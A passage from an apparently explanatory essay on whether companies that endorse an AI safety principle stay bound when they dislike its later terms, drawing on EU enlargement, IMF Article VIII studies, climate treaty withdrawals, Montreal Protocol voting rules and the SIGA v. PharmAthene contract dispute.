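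Ukraine is a more recent test. It applied to join the EU days after Russia's full-scale invasion began in February 2022 and became a candidate that June. In December 2023, EU leaders agreed to open negotiations. In the 2024 debate, Antoaneta Dimitrova argues that President Zelenskyy achieved this partly by presenting Ukraine's defence as a defence of Europe's values, a claim that EU leaders then repeated in their speeches. She concedes that the war mattered, but points out that earlier Russian aggression had not led the EU to offer membership, and that the EU could have armed Ukraine without making it a candidate. This makes entrapment plausible, but the invasion changed so much at once that the effect of the speeches is hard to isolate.

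Viktor Orbán, as Hungary's prime minister, was much harder to shame. He threatened for weeks to veto the talks with Ukraine, then left the room while the other leaders agreed to them. The Commission had just released €10.2 billion for Hungary that it had frozen over rule-of-law violations. Thomas Risse concludes that nobody can entrap a government that rejects the community's principles and doesn't care about its reputation there. The other members have to pay such a government or find a way around it.

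Ulrich Sedelmeier tested the theory on eleven vetoes against countries trying to join the EU or NATO. He counted a veto as consistent with the theory if the objecting government appealed to shared principles or had itself drifted away from them. By his coding, three vetoes fit the theory, four are unclear and four contradict it. In two of the contradicting cases, Greece blocked North Macedonia from both organisations for about a decade over the country's name, although Greece was a liberal democracy and no shared principle supported its objection.

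The test favors the theory by counting it as correct both when members behave well and when badly behaved members behave badly. But it also works against the theory by including only cases in which somebody objected. Schimmelfennig replies that formal vetoes are rare and that a fair test would include the decisions nobody blocked. He is right, but the Greek case is still a problem for his view because it suggests that even a member in good standing can resist for years if it cares enough about the issue and its voters agree.

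EU governments continue to endorse the right of refugees to protection while making it very hard for refugees to reach a place where they can claim it. Sandra Lavenex calls this organised hypocrisy. Such governments keep their reputation as supporters of the principle while avoiding most of the obligations it imposes.

### The Helsinki Final Act

Outsiders and ordinary citizens can also cite a principle against those who endorsed it. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which had no legal force. Communist governments regarded it as a victory because it recognised their disputed borders, but it also affirmed respect for human rights. LeBlanc (2002), in a review of *The Helsinki Effect*, explains that the Act also endorsed non-intervention in other states' affairs, and that most people at the time expected non-intervention to prevail if it conflicted with human rights.

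Thomas (2001), in *The Helsinki Effect*, argues that the human rights language in the Helsinki Final Act mattered far more than the signatories expected. Citizens could demand that their governments honor what those governments had signed. In this account, the language gave opponents of communist rule a common platform, changed what East and West negotiated about, and contributed directly to the fall of communism in Eastern Europe. Snyder, in *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War*, stresses the audience for these commitments and shows how a network of activists across several countries made human rights a central subject of East-West diplomacy.

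Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, object that this story gives too much credit to Helsinki and the West. Soviet dissidents were already appealing to human rights in the late 1960s. In Poland, left-wing Catholics and disillusioned reform communists developed their own ideas about rights and dignity after the government crushed student protests in 1968. When Polish intellectuals tried to win over workers in 1976, a year after Helsinki, they avoided the language of human rights and talked about workplace problems. Bulgaria's Communist Party had promised workers more social and economic rights in return for higher productivity, and workers used those promises against the state when it failed to keep them.

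The criticism seriously weakens the claim that one document set off the dissent, but it weakens the idea of entrapment much less. The Bulgarian workers were also quoting their government's own words back at it, in their case from older domestic promises. Such promises may even have been harder to escape, because the governments had made them in their own vocabulary and to their own people.

### People who see no contradiction

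Entrapment depends on somebody noticing a gap between the principle and the member's conduct and thinking badly of it. Research on racial attitudes gives some reason to doubt that this will happen. In what psychologists call the principle-implementation gap, people accept equality as an ideal but oppose measures meant to achieve it. Few white Americans now defend segregated schools, for example, but many have opposed busing children between districts to integrate them.

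Dixon, Durrheim and Tredoux (2007), in *Intergroup Contact and Attitudes Toward the Principle and Practice of Racial Equality*, surveyed 1,917 Black and White South Africans by random-digit-dialled telephone about their racial attitudes and their contact with each other. They found persistent resistance among White respondents to policies meant to correct the injustices of apartheid. *Principle-Policy and Principle-Personal Gaps in Americans' Diversity Attitudes* found that Americans supported diversity in principle more than they supported policies that promote it. The gap was roughly normally distributed around a substantial level of contradiction, so it was not confined to a few hypocrites.

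Many people who support racial equality in principle but oppose policies meant to achieve it don't seem to feel inconsistent. Dixon, Durrheim and Thomae (2017), in *The principle-implementation gap in attitudes towards racial inequality*, review the research and argue that psychologists should pay more attention to how ordinary people explain this gap, because their explanations justify it and make it seem normal. Some of the explanations may also be sound, since a person can want equality but doubt that a particular policy will bring it about. Researchers can't distinguish good reasons from excuses using only a survey of support for the principle and opposition to the policy.

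These findings don't refute Schimmelfennig's argument, which requires only that the brakemen feared exposure, whether or not they felt shame. Survey respondents usually have no rival who might expose their earlier answers. But if the public also likes the principle and dislikes the terms, it may find the dissenter's excuse reasonable, and the dissenter then has little to fear. Entrapment probably works better in front of people who would benefit from the terms, or who know the subject well enough to recognize a poor excuse.

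### What a dissenter will say first

If this view is right, a later dissenter will dispute how the principle is interpreted before disowning the principle itself. France argued that the members should first integrate more deeply, without saying that it opposed a united Europe. In 1997 Belgium, France and Italy declared that the EU had to reform its institutions before enlarging, and took care to show that they weren't trying to block enlargement.

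Communist governments did much the same with human rights. In 1976 Poland amended its constitution to tie rights to obligations, and the Soviet leadership presented its new constitution as proof that it already complied. Richardson-Little and colleagues note that these governments did not distance themselves from the idea of human rights even as dissident groups multiplied.

A firm in E's position will probably say that outside inspectors would endanger security, and that security is part of safety. It may be right, so the other members have to answer the argument. They should also ask the firm to say publicly which checks would be safe. If it names one, it has made a new, more specific promise that they can quote later. But a firm's endorsement never constrained it much if it renounces the principle as soon as it dislikes the terms and loses little by doing so.

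## The view that endorsement only postpones departure

Sceptics doubt that endorsements constrain members much. They think a member does roughly what it would have done anyway, and leaves once staying becomes too burdensome.

One objection to this view is that states keep most of the treaties they sign, although they seldom face punishment for breaking them. But a good record of compliance could mean either that an agreement changed what its members do or that it required little they weren't already doing.

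### Agreements that ask for little

By the mid-1990s, a group of lawyers and political scientists had concluded from this record that enforcement hardly matters. They blamed most breaches on vague wording, weak administrations and economic shocks, and recommended advice and money rather than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected that states seldom write treaties they expect to break.

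They imagine a school-board member whose district has cut orchestra rehearsals by 75%. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, but the orchestras that practise less may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn.

Depth is the treaty equivalent of musical difficulty. Downs and colleagues define it as how far an agreement makes its members depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each can punish the other's cheating by raising its tariffs again. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% holds if the punishment lasts two periods, but one that cuts them by more than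 about 37% fails even if the punishment lasts forever.

Arms control gives this some support. The American-Soviet SALT II treaty limited missile launchers and bombers but allowed each side's nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%, close to what both had planned. Trade agreements did become more demanding, but members also strengthened the penalties. A country that lost a dispute under the old GATT rules could block the ruling, whereas under the World Trade Organization retaliation goes ahead unless every member opposes it.

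Some of their other evidence is weaker. They treat the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals as shallow, but its members later tightened it into a near-total phase-out. They also admit that several arms treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without enforcement provisions, but discount them because the Soviet system was collapsing. Discounting each treaty is reasonable, but it leaves few examples that could count against their argument.

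The argument is especially strong for a general principle, which requires almost nothing because it has no terms yet. If a firm has honoured "slow down when safeguards lag" for three years, but nobody asked it to slow down in that time, its record gives little reason to expect that it will accept a compute cap.

### Does signing change anything?

The best-studied test of whether agreements constrain their members or merely screen them involves Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A country that accepts the article's obligations promises not to restrict its current account, which means that people and firms must be able to get foreign currency to pay for imports, interest and other routine transactions. A country can belong to the IMF for decades without making this promise, so researchers can compare countries that have made it with countries that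 haven't. A country can't take the promise back, though the IMF rarely punishes a breach.

Article VIII imposes a specific duty, and a government that regrets accepting it can break it but cannot withdraw from it. The studies therefore show whether a promise changes conduct, which is only part of what we want to know about members who later object.

Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, examined 133 countries between 1967 and 1997. She controlled for economic conditions such as growth, currency reserves and swings in the terms of trade, and for how long each country had gone without restrictions. Otherwise similar countries had an 87% chance of restricting their current accounts if they hadn't accepted Article VIII and a 69% chance if they had. The gap was widest, at about 27 percentage points, two years after a country's last restriction, and had almost vanished by the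 sixth year. Simmons thinks governments complied to protect their reputation with investors, since the IMF did little to force them to.

Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data and found that much of the change came before countries signed. About four years before signing, the share of countries with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. The IMF usually urged a country to sign only after it had removed most of its restrictions. Simply comparing signatories with other countries therefore mixes the effect of signing with the effects of whatever led countries to sign.

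A government's private belief in open markets is hard to measure, so researchers cannot easily control for it. Von Stein therefore built a model that jointly estimates which countries sign, which signatories impose restrictions, and which non-signatories do. It allows unmeasured influences on signing to affect restrictions in both groups. Among signatories, the correlation between the unmeasured influences on signing and those on restricting was −0.53, so the factors that made a country more likely to sign also made it less likely to restrict. She then predicted how an average non-signatory would behave with and without signing. Signing made restrictions 13 percentage points less likely in the first year after a country lifted them, and made almost no difference after that.

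She did not conclude that Article VIII is useless. If governments have to reform their policies before they can sign, investors can tell from a signature which governments are serious. But this only works if signing is hard. Almost any company can endorse a general principle with little effort, so endorsement may neither constrain members nor screen them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen which governments join and constrain those that do. A government that expects to suffer consequences for breaking a promise will make only promises it thinks it can keep, so a treaty's power to constrain is a reason to expect screening. And if a country changes its policy so that it can sign, the treaty has affected it before the signature.

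They also found a technical fault in the reanalysis. One of its variables marked every year after a country had signed, so it perfectly predicted whether the country was a signatory, and such models can't handle a perfect predictor. When they reran the model assuming no hidden influences, the estimated first-year effect was 13.7 points, compared with 9.8 in their rerun of the full version, so selection explained about four points. Most of the remaining gap between the two studies came from other choices, such as how to allow for the passage of time.

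Their own method was to pair each signatory with a very similar country that hadn't signed. They matched six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year with periods from other countries that had the same record of restrictions over the first four years. They also matched on income, trade, membership of the GATT and openness to foreign capital, the last two as signs of a government's commitment to free markets.

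| Study | Method | Estimated reduction in the chance of restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons | Compares all countries, allowing for economic conditions | 18 points overall, 27 at its peak |
| von Stein | Also allows for unmeasured motives | 13 points in the first year, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins | Pairs signatories with similar non-signatories | 24 points in the year after signing (95% interval: 4 to 43) |

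The reply is convincing about the faulty model but less so about the size of the effect. The estimate has a very wide margin of error and covers only the year after signing. Simmons and Hopkins accept that matching can't rule out hidden motives. They found matches for only 42 to 47 of their 66 signatories, and in one set of matches about two thirds of the signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed. Since the IMF generally expected countries to remove restrictions before signing, they may have made some of the sudden improvement to meet that expectation.

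*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (Grieco, Gelpi and Warren 2009) is the most useful study here because it examines governments whose preferences had changed. When power in a signatory country shifted from right to left, Article VIII constrained the country less but still had a significant effect. A new government that inherits a promise it dislikes is much like a member who later objects, so this finding is evidence against the strong sceptical claim that promises do nothing once preferences change.

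The promise seems to have constrained governments somewhat, mostly in the first few years after they lifted restrictions. Simmons points out that countries which have lived without restrictions for years seldom want them back, with or without a treaty, so the smaller effect in later years doesn't necessarily mean that the promise weakened. The temptation to break a safety pledge, by contrast, could grow as the technology becomes more valuable.

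### A model of exit

A simple model shows what follows if the sceptics are right. A member leaves in the first year that the burden of staying exceeds its penalty for leaving. The burden is 1 in the first year and rises by 1 each year as the terms tighten. The penalty in year *t* is its starting value times 0.8<sup>*t*</sup>, so it shrinks by a fifth each year as the public forgets who promised what.

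| Year | Burden | Exit cost if it starts at 5 | Exit cost if it starts at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.20 | 6.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.56: leaves | 5.12 |
| 4 | 4 | | 4.10 |
| 5 | 5 | | 3.28: leaves |

A member whose endorsement starts at 5 leaves in year 3, and doubling that starting value keeps it in for two more years. Departure is certain in both cases because one number always rises and the other always falls, so the strength of the original endorsement affects only when the member leaves.

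If the exit cost instead stays at 10 and the burden stops rising at 4, the member never leaves. Both changes are necessary. If only the burden stops rising, the member still leaves in year 5. If only the exit cost stays fixed, the member leaves in year 11.

An exit cost that starts at 100 and shrinks by a fifth each year also stops deterring departure in year 11, so a lasting exit cost of 10 works for as long as a fading one that starts ten times larger. Embarrassment usually fades, but the loss of access to a market or to a contract that only members can bid for may last. An exit cost can also drop suddenly when other members leave first, as happened in the net-zero alliances.

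Some of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes that a member considers only the current year, which is sensible if leaving also has a yearly cost, such as lost market access. But if leaving costs 10 once and staying costs 4 every year, a member that looks three years ahead will leave, because staying would cost 12. The model also ignores that a member can stay without complying, and so avoid the exit cost and most of the burden.

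Leaving does have consequences, at least for states. Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations* that withdrawing from a treaty harms a state's relations with the treaty's other members, which then ratify fewer agreements with it. He also notes that states react very differently to the same public withdrawal. A company thinking of leaving a pledge therefore has most reason to worry about the other members, especially if it needs them as customers or partners.

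### Why members fight over terms that will last

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) gives a reason to think that a member which fights hard over the terms means to keep them, contrary to what the sceptical view suggests. States that want to cooperate must first agree on one of several possible deals and then stop each other from cheating on it. Political scientists had mostly studied how to prevent cheating, and had found that cooperation is easier when states expect to deal with each other for a long time, since each has more to lose from retaliation. Fearon showed that the same long future makes it harder to agree on a deal, because a slightly better version is worth holding out for if it will last for decades.

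He models the bargaining as a war of attrition. Two states prefer either of two deals to none, but each prefers a different one and waits for the other to give in. While they wait, neither gets the benefits of cooperation. In one of his examples, the better deal is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. Even in the slowest case the model allows, they have about a 63% chance of agreeing within a year, and the average delay is one year. If they discount the future by only 5% a year, the same formula gives an average delay of two years and about a 39% chance of agreeing within the first year.

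The result assumes that only two deals are possible. When negotiators can agree on something in between, theory gives no clear answer, though long standoffs remain possible if neither side knows how badly the other needs an agreement.

Fearon also argues that parties who expect any deal to be unenforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, and may sign something vague for political purposes. So companies may agree quickly on a principle because none of them expects to have to carry it out. A bitter fight over the terms is better evidence than quick agreement that the members expect the terms to bind them. Firm B, which opposed the compute cap in the three-firm example, has more reason to fight a permanent cap than one that expires after two years.

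Terms with an end date may be a practical compromise. Members can agree on them sooner because less depends on them. But each member has less to lose from cheating as the end approaches, and members will have to argue over the terms again when they expire.

### Threats to leave

A member that dislikes the terms can threaten to leave and see what the others offer. Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas, political scientists who study withdrawals from international organisations, find that states often make such threats to renegotiate. In *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), they counted about 200 withdrawals from 493 organisations since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their preferences had moved away from those of the other members, or when other states had already left. Nationalism was not the main driver. *Exit from International Organizations* (2025) treats leaving and threatening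 to leave as a costly way of negotiating changes to an organisation.

The United States got the Universal Postal Union to change its terms by giving notice that it would leave. The union sets the rates that national postal services pay one another for delivering foreign mail, and the US government thought these rates made it too cheap to send small parcels from China. In October 2018 the United States gave a year's notice. In September 2019 the members agreed to let countries that receive a lot of foreign mail set their own rates sooner, and the United States stayed.

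If members can renegotiate, the burden in the exit model is no longer fixed. Suppose the member whose exit cost started at 10 announces in year 5 that it is about to leave, and the others cut its burden from 5 to 3. Its exit cost that year is 3.28, so it stays. In year 6 its exit cost falls to 2.62, and it will leave unless the others concede more. Concessions keep the member permanently only if its exit cost has stopped falling or if its complaint was about one particular term, as it was at the postal union.

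The other members also have to guess whether the threat to leave is real, because a member that would lose heavily by leaving has good reason to hide it. If the group gives in to every threat, its members will learn to make them, and the terms will shrink to what the least willing member accepts. But a group that never gives in will lose some members that one reasonable amendment would have kept.

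### The United States and the climate convention

The United States is the longest-running example of a dissenter that stayed formally committed to the principle, in its case the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change. The 1992 convention commits its members to preventing dangerous human interference with the climate. Developed countries are expected to take the lead, but the convention sets no binding limit on any country's emissions. Developed countries accepted only a loosely worded aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000.

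President George H. W. Bush signed the convention in June 1992, and the Senate approved it that October. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that any later agreement on binding targets would have to come back to the Senate. The United States thus endorsed the principle but openly reserved judgment on the terms. Its emissions rose by more than a tenth over the decade.

In 1995 the members, including the United States, agreed to negotiate binding targets for developed countries and no new commitments for developing ones. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any such agreement unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period, and any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. That December the Kyoto Protocol gave the United States a target of 7% below its 1990 emissions, with no targets for China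 or India. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001 but kept the country in the convention.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 addressed much of the American objection. Every country, rich or poor, would submit a plan and choose its own target. The United States joined in 2016 and announced in June 2017 that it would leave. But no country could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and the notice period lasted another year. The exit became final only on 4 November 2020, the day after Americans voted President Trump out. The country rejoined under President Biden after only 107 days outside the agreement. In January 2025 Trump gave notice again. The three-year bar no longer applied, and the second exit took effect on 27 January 2026.

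By then the president had gone further, ordering the government on 7 January 2026 to withdraw from the convention itself. A withdrawal takes effect no sooner than a year after the United Nations receives formal notice, so even a notice sent that day could not have ended American membership before January 2027. As of early December 2026, the United States is still a party. Lawyers disagree about whether a later president could rely on the Senate's 1992 vote to rejoin or would need a new one.

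The US record on climate agreements largely fits the sceptical view. The United States stayed in the UN climate convention for more than three decades while it required little, but rejected or abandoned the agreements meant to add more specific commitments. Endorsing the convention in 1992 did not make the Senate any more willing to accept the Kyoto Protocol.

But the exit model doesn't explain the decision to leave the convention, because the burden of membership had barely risen. The government had changed, and the new one valued membership less. A member can suddenly decide to leave even when the terms haven't changed. The model also doesn't account for the return to the Paris Agreement in 2021. Departure can be temporary, and is more likely to be if the rules make leaving slow and rejoining quick.

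### When delay is worth having

Even if the sceptics are right that endorsement only postpones departure, the delay can still be valuable. In the exit model, the member whose exit cost starts at 10 stays through years 3 and 4, after the other member has left. If it complies during those years, the group gets two more years of restraint when the terms have begun to require something.

The lasting value of those years depends on what people do with them. Suppose that, by the end of year 4, a legislature turns the terms into law, sets the penalty for ignoring them at 10 a year, and keeps the burden at 4. The second member, which would otherwise have left in year 5, will then comply indefinitely. The law can also bind the first member, but only after two years in which nothing restrained it. Delay is also useful if engineers finish the safeguards the members were waiting for, or if inspectors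 develop a way to detect previously undetectable breaches.

Without such work, delaying a departure may do harm. Legislators may put off a law because a pledge already exists, and a firm that plans to leave can use the time to catch up with rivals that are holding back. The longer those rivals rely on the pledge, the more they lose when it ends.

The history of oil pollution at sea, as told by Downs and colleagues, includes both kinds of delay. From 1954 governments limited the oil that tankers could discharge, but they could seldom catch violations, and for more than two decades discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the legal limit. In 1978 they agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which kept the water from mixing with oil and which inspectors could check in port. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, and detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Almost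 all owners installed the tanks, despite strong financial reasons not to.

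## The view that members are bound only when someone may settle the terms

The firms that endorsed "slow down when safeguards lag" never settled whether D must have its pausing procedure ready by 1 March or by 1 September. On the fourth view, D has to accept 1 March only if the firms also agreed on who would choose the date. If they had signed a rule such as "a two-thirds vote of the members will fix all deadlines", D would have to meet even a deadline it had voted against. Without such a rule, D has only endorsed an aim and agreed to keep talking.

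### Locke's argument for the majority

The classic version of this argument is in chapter VIII of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke starts with free and equal people whom nobody may rule without their consent. He thinks that when they agree to unite in a political community, they also agree to follow the majority. He argues that a single body can move only one way at a time, so it has to go where the greater force carries it.

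The comparison with moving bodies proves little, since a committee can also decide nothing. Locke's better argument is that someone who had to obey only the decisions they agreed with would be as free as they were before joining, and the agreement "would signify nothing, and be no compact". Requiring everybody's consent to every decision would not help, because illness and business keep some people away, and those who attend have different opinions and interests. Locke compared joining on those terms to the theatre visit of Cato, the Roman senator who supposedly went in only to walk out again.

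Unanimity is harder to reach in a larger group. If each member independently has a 90% chance of accepting a proposal, six members will all accept it about 53% of the time, but a hundred will do so only about once in 38,000 attempts. Members who bargain with one another can improve on these odds, so six companies can manage without majority rule much more easily than a country can.

Locke infers consent to majority rule from the act of joining, unless the members expressly require more than a majority. The inference is plausible for a political community, which may fall apart if it can't make decisions. A pledge can last for years without its signatories deciding anything together, so a firm that signs one hasn't obviously agreed to let the others outvote it. Anyone who wants a pledge to have majority rule should write it into the text.

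He also exaggerates when he says that a member that need not follow the majority has committed to nothing. D still has to warn the others before it backs out, and to propose terms it could accept. But neither duty determines whether D must be ready on 1 March.

### Why members hesitate to accept a procedure

One objection to this view is that firms will sign a principle much more readily than a rule that lets others decide what it means. In the three-firm example, Firm A would lose 2 from an auditor's veto and expected to gain 2 − 4*p* from signing, where *p* is the chance of the veto. That assumes A must accept whatever the group decides. If A can instead leave without penalty when the decision goes against it, the −2 becomes 0 and its expected gain rises to 2 − 2*p*. A would therefore sign the bare principle unless the veto was certain, but would accept a binding procedure only if the chance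 of a veto was below one half.

However, the second calculation assumes that B and C stay when they lose. A gains 3 from the cap only if B accepts a loss of 2, and B is equally free to leave. If every firm leaves when it loses, no set of terms keeps all three in. The right to leave makes the principle easy to sign, but A can't count on the gains that made signing attractive, because the other firms have the same right.

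The order of voting decides which terms win among these three firms, so promising to follow the majority would not be enough. They would also have to agree on an agenda, or on a chair they all trust. Rivals that vote on how much each may build also risk breaking competition law, and AI companies already face an antitrust suit.

People sometimes find a procedure easier to accept than any particular result, as Australian supporters of federation did with their 1893 plan to draft a constitution and put it to the voters. Members can also make a procedure less worrying by limiting what it may decide, setting the majority it needs, and limiting how long those who lose a vote must stay.

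### Majority votes under the Montreal Protocol

The members of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, used all three limits. Article 2(9) of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets them change the restrictions on chemicals that the treaty already controls, a change known as an adjustment. The secretariat must send them the proposal at least six months before they meet. At the meeting they must try to reach consensus, and if they fail, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after they receive formal notice.

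The parties need an amendment to control a new chemical, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. At their 1997 meeting they adopted both an amendment and adjustments, which needed no ratification, as the decisions in the University of Oregon's treaty database show. Once enough countries had ratified the amendment to bring it into force, it applied to each further country only from the ninetieth day after that country ratified.

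The members have also argued about what kind of majority should count. Under the original rule, the two thirds had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals, so a few heavy users could block any adjustment if together they consumed more than half. An amendment agreed in London in 1990 dropped that requirement, according to the text reproduced by UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency. The two thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries that the treaty treats more leniently and a majority of the other parties.

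Suppose 100 of those developing countries and 50 others vote. An adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 51 from the developing countries and 26 from the others. If all 100 developing countries vote for it and nobody else does, it fails. If 74 developing countries and 26 others vote for it, it passes, and the remaining 50 countries have to apply a limit they opposed.

The parties used this procedure at their seventh meeting, in 1995, to lower the limit on HCFCs, which manufacturers used in place of the more destructive CFCs. The treaty had let a developed country consume as much HCFC each year as it had in 1989, plus an amount equal to 3.1% of its 1989 CFC consumption. The meeting lowered the percentage to 2.8%, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. For a country that had consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFCs in 1989, weighted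 by their effect on ozone, the change cut its yearly HCFC allowance by 300 tonnes.

The parties must try for consensus before they vote, so an adjustment may have been adopted without anyone being outvoted. The voting rule can still affect the talks, because a government that can be outvoted gains less by holding out than one with a veto.

A party that objects to an adjustment may withdraw on a year's notice after its first four years under the treaty's controls. An adjustment takes effect after six months, so a country that gave notice as soon as it lost the vote would still have to apply the new limit for about six months. The treaty also generally bars parties from trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which gives them a reason to stay.

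The protocol is good evidence that a procedure can bind dissenters, because governments that would never let others choose their duties in general agreed to let others choose some of the numbers. Firms could divide their decisions in the same way. A two-thirds vote might change a deadline or a threshold, while any new kind of duty would need each firm's signature. D, which dislikes a date, would then have to accept the result of a vote, but E, which objects to any external check, would have to do so only if it had already agreed to some kind of check.

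### Courts that enforce a duty to negotiate

Companies that don't want to vote on each other's affairs can leave disputes to a court. But when a seller and a buyer sign a paper saying they will agree on a price next month, courts have traditionally refused to enforce it, because a judge can't order a sale without knowing the price. Lawyers call this an "agreement to agree".

Some American courts will nevertheless enforce a promise to negotiate. In 1987 Pierre Leval, a federal judge in New York, distinguished two types of preliminary agreement. *Delaware Supreme Court Issues Must Read Contract Decision* (2015) explains that in a Type I agreement, the parties have settled the essential terms but haven't yet put them into a formal contract. The agreement binds them much as the formal contract would. In a Type II agreement, they have settled some major terms and agreed to negotiate the rest in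 good faith. They may still fail to reach a deal because they honestly differ. But neither side may renounce the deal, abandon the talks or insist on conditions that conflict with the terms already settled, according to *Supreme Court Affirms Liability of SIGA Technologies to PharmAthene* (2013).

In a dispute over a smallpox drug, the Delaware courts showed how expensive it can be to break a Type II agreement. Seitz (2015) recounts the dispute for the majority of the state's Supreme Court in *SIGA Technologies, Inc. v. PharmAthene, Inc.* In late 2005 SIGA, a small drug company, was running out of money and needed about $16 million to finish developing the drug. It turned to PharmAthene, another biodefence company, and in January 2006 they drew up a term sheet for a licence, with the footer "Non Binding Terms". PharmAthene would get exclusive worldwide rights for a fee of $6 million, up to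 $10 million more if the drug reached certain milestones, and royalties of 8% to 12%.

The two companies then decided to merge instead. In March PharmAthene lent SIGA $3 million, and the loan agreement required both companies to negotiate a licence in good faith, in accordance with the term sheet, if the merger fell through. The merger agreement, which they signed on 8 June, had a similar clause.

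The next day SIGA heard that it had won a $5.4 million government grant. Its finance chief replied that it was "a damn shame we had to merge". Successful trials and a $16.5 million contract followed, and in October SIGA ended the merger. In November it asked PharmAthene for $40 million to $45 million upfront and half the profits. A year earlier, the companies had put the drug's market potential at between $1 billion and $1.26 billion, but SIGA's internal estimates now ran from about $2.3 billion to $5.6 billion. In December its lawyer wrote that if PharmAthene insisted the term sheet was binding, the companies had "nothing more to talk about". PharmAthene sued about a week later.

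SIGA is almost a textbook later dissenter. It accepted the outline when it was desperate, and objected to it once the drug looked valuable.

In 2013 the Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's finding that SIGA had negotiated in bad faith. It also held that one side can claim expectation damages, meaning what it would have gained from the deal, if the two sides would have reached a deal but for the other's bad faith. The trial court then awarded PharmAthene $113 million, and the Supreme Court affirmed the award in 2015. SIGA put the total with interest at about $195 million.

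The size of the award depended on that rule. Some courts allow only reliance damages, which repay what the injured party spent or gave up because it trusted the promise. Morris James' *Supreme Court Upholds Expectation Damages Award For Breach of A Preliminary Agreement* notes that the dissenting opinion in 2015 made this point. A company whose drug has become worth billions could break its promise, cover only the other side's costs, and still make a large profit.

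SIGA lost even though the term sheet was marked "Non Binding Terms", because it had promised in two binding contracts to negotiate along the lines of that sheet. A safety pledge that its members call voluntary might become legally binding in the same way, if a later contract with a customer or a government obliged a firm to follow it.

A duty to negotiate doesn't necessarily fix the terms in the outline. The trial judge originally thought that good-faith bargaining would have raised the upfront and milestone payments from $16 million to around $40 million. The Supreme Court was stricter, holding that neither side could in good faith propose terms inconsistent with the term sheet. Both courts could compare SIGA's demands with the figures in the term sheet. But "slow down when safeguards lag" contains no dates, so if D proposes September, a judge couldn't use the principle to show that the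 proposal is unreasonable.

### The English objection

English law took the opposite position in the House of Lords' decision in *Walford and Others v Miles and Another* (1992). In March 1987 Mr and Mrs Miles agreed in principle to sell a photographic processing company and its London premises to the Walford brothers for £2 million, "subject to contract". In England, that phrase means that neither side is committed until they sign the formal contract. Mr Miles also promised by telephone that he would stop dealing with anyone else if the brothers' bank confirmed by Friday that it would finance the purchase. The bank's letter arrived in time. Less than two weeks later, the couple told the brothers that they were selling to a company associated with their auditors, which had matched the price. Mrs Miles said they were worried that they and their staff wouldn't get on with Martin Walford.

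The brothers argued that Mr Miles had implicitly promised to keep negotiating in good faith for as long as the couple wanted to sell. They put the true value at about £3 million and claimed the £1 million difference. They got £700 for wasted expenses, a claim the Mileses had stopped contesting.

Lord Ackner, who gave the leading speech, thought a duty to negotiate was too uncertain to enforce. The couple didn't have to reach a deal, so they had to be free to stop at some point, but nobody could say when. The brothers' lawyer suggested they could stop for any "proper reason" they honestly believed in, even an irrational one. A judge would then have to work out whether they had really ended the talks because of the staff. Lord Ackner also thought a duty of good faith didn't suit negotiators, because they are adversaries. Mills and Loveridge, in *The Uncertain Future of Walford v. Miles*, find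 this reasoning faulty and cite later English decisions about mediation against it.

The Lords went too far, at least when the parties have written down an outline. The Delaware judges could assess SIGA's sincerity by comparing its demands with the term sheet. But Lord Ackner's worry about uncertainty applies fully to a vague pledge. If firms have agreed only to slow down when safeguards lag, a court has little basis for deciding whether one of them left the talks for a proper reason.

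The Lords did say that English law would enforce a promise not to negotiate with anyone else for a fixed period, if the other side gave something in return. A judge could decide whether such a promise had been broken by checking the dates. Firms that can't agree on terms could make a similar promise to each other, such as not to train a larger model before 1 June while they negotiate. The promise wouldn't oblige them to reach an agreement, but a breach would be easy to recognise.

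### A court that works out a reasonable price

Patent owners have gone further than SIGA did by promising to grant licences at a reasonable price without any term sheet setting that price.

Devices from different manufacturers have to work together, so standards bodies write technical specifications for things like Wi-Fi. These often include patented inventions. Once a standard is widely used, manufacturers can't easily avoid those patents, and the owner can charge far more than the invention would otherwise be worth. Standards bodies therefore ask owners to promise licences on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" (RAND) terms. If a patent owner refuses, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, leaves the technology out of its standard.

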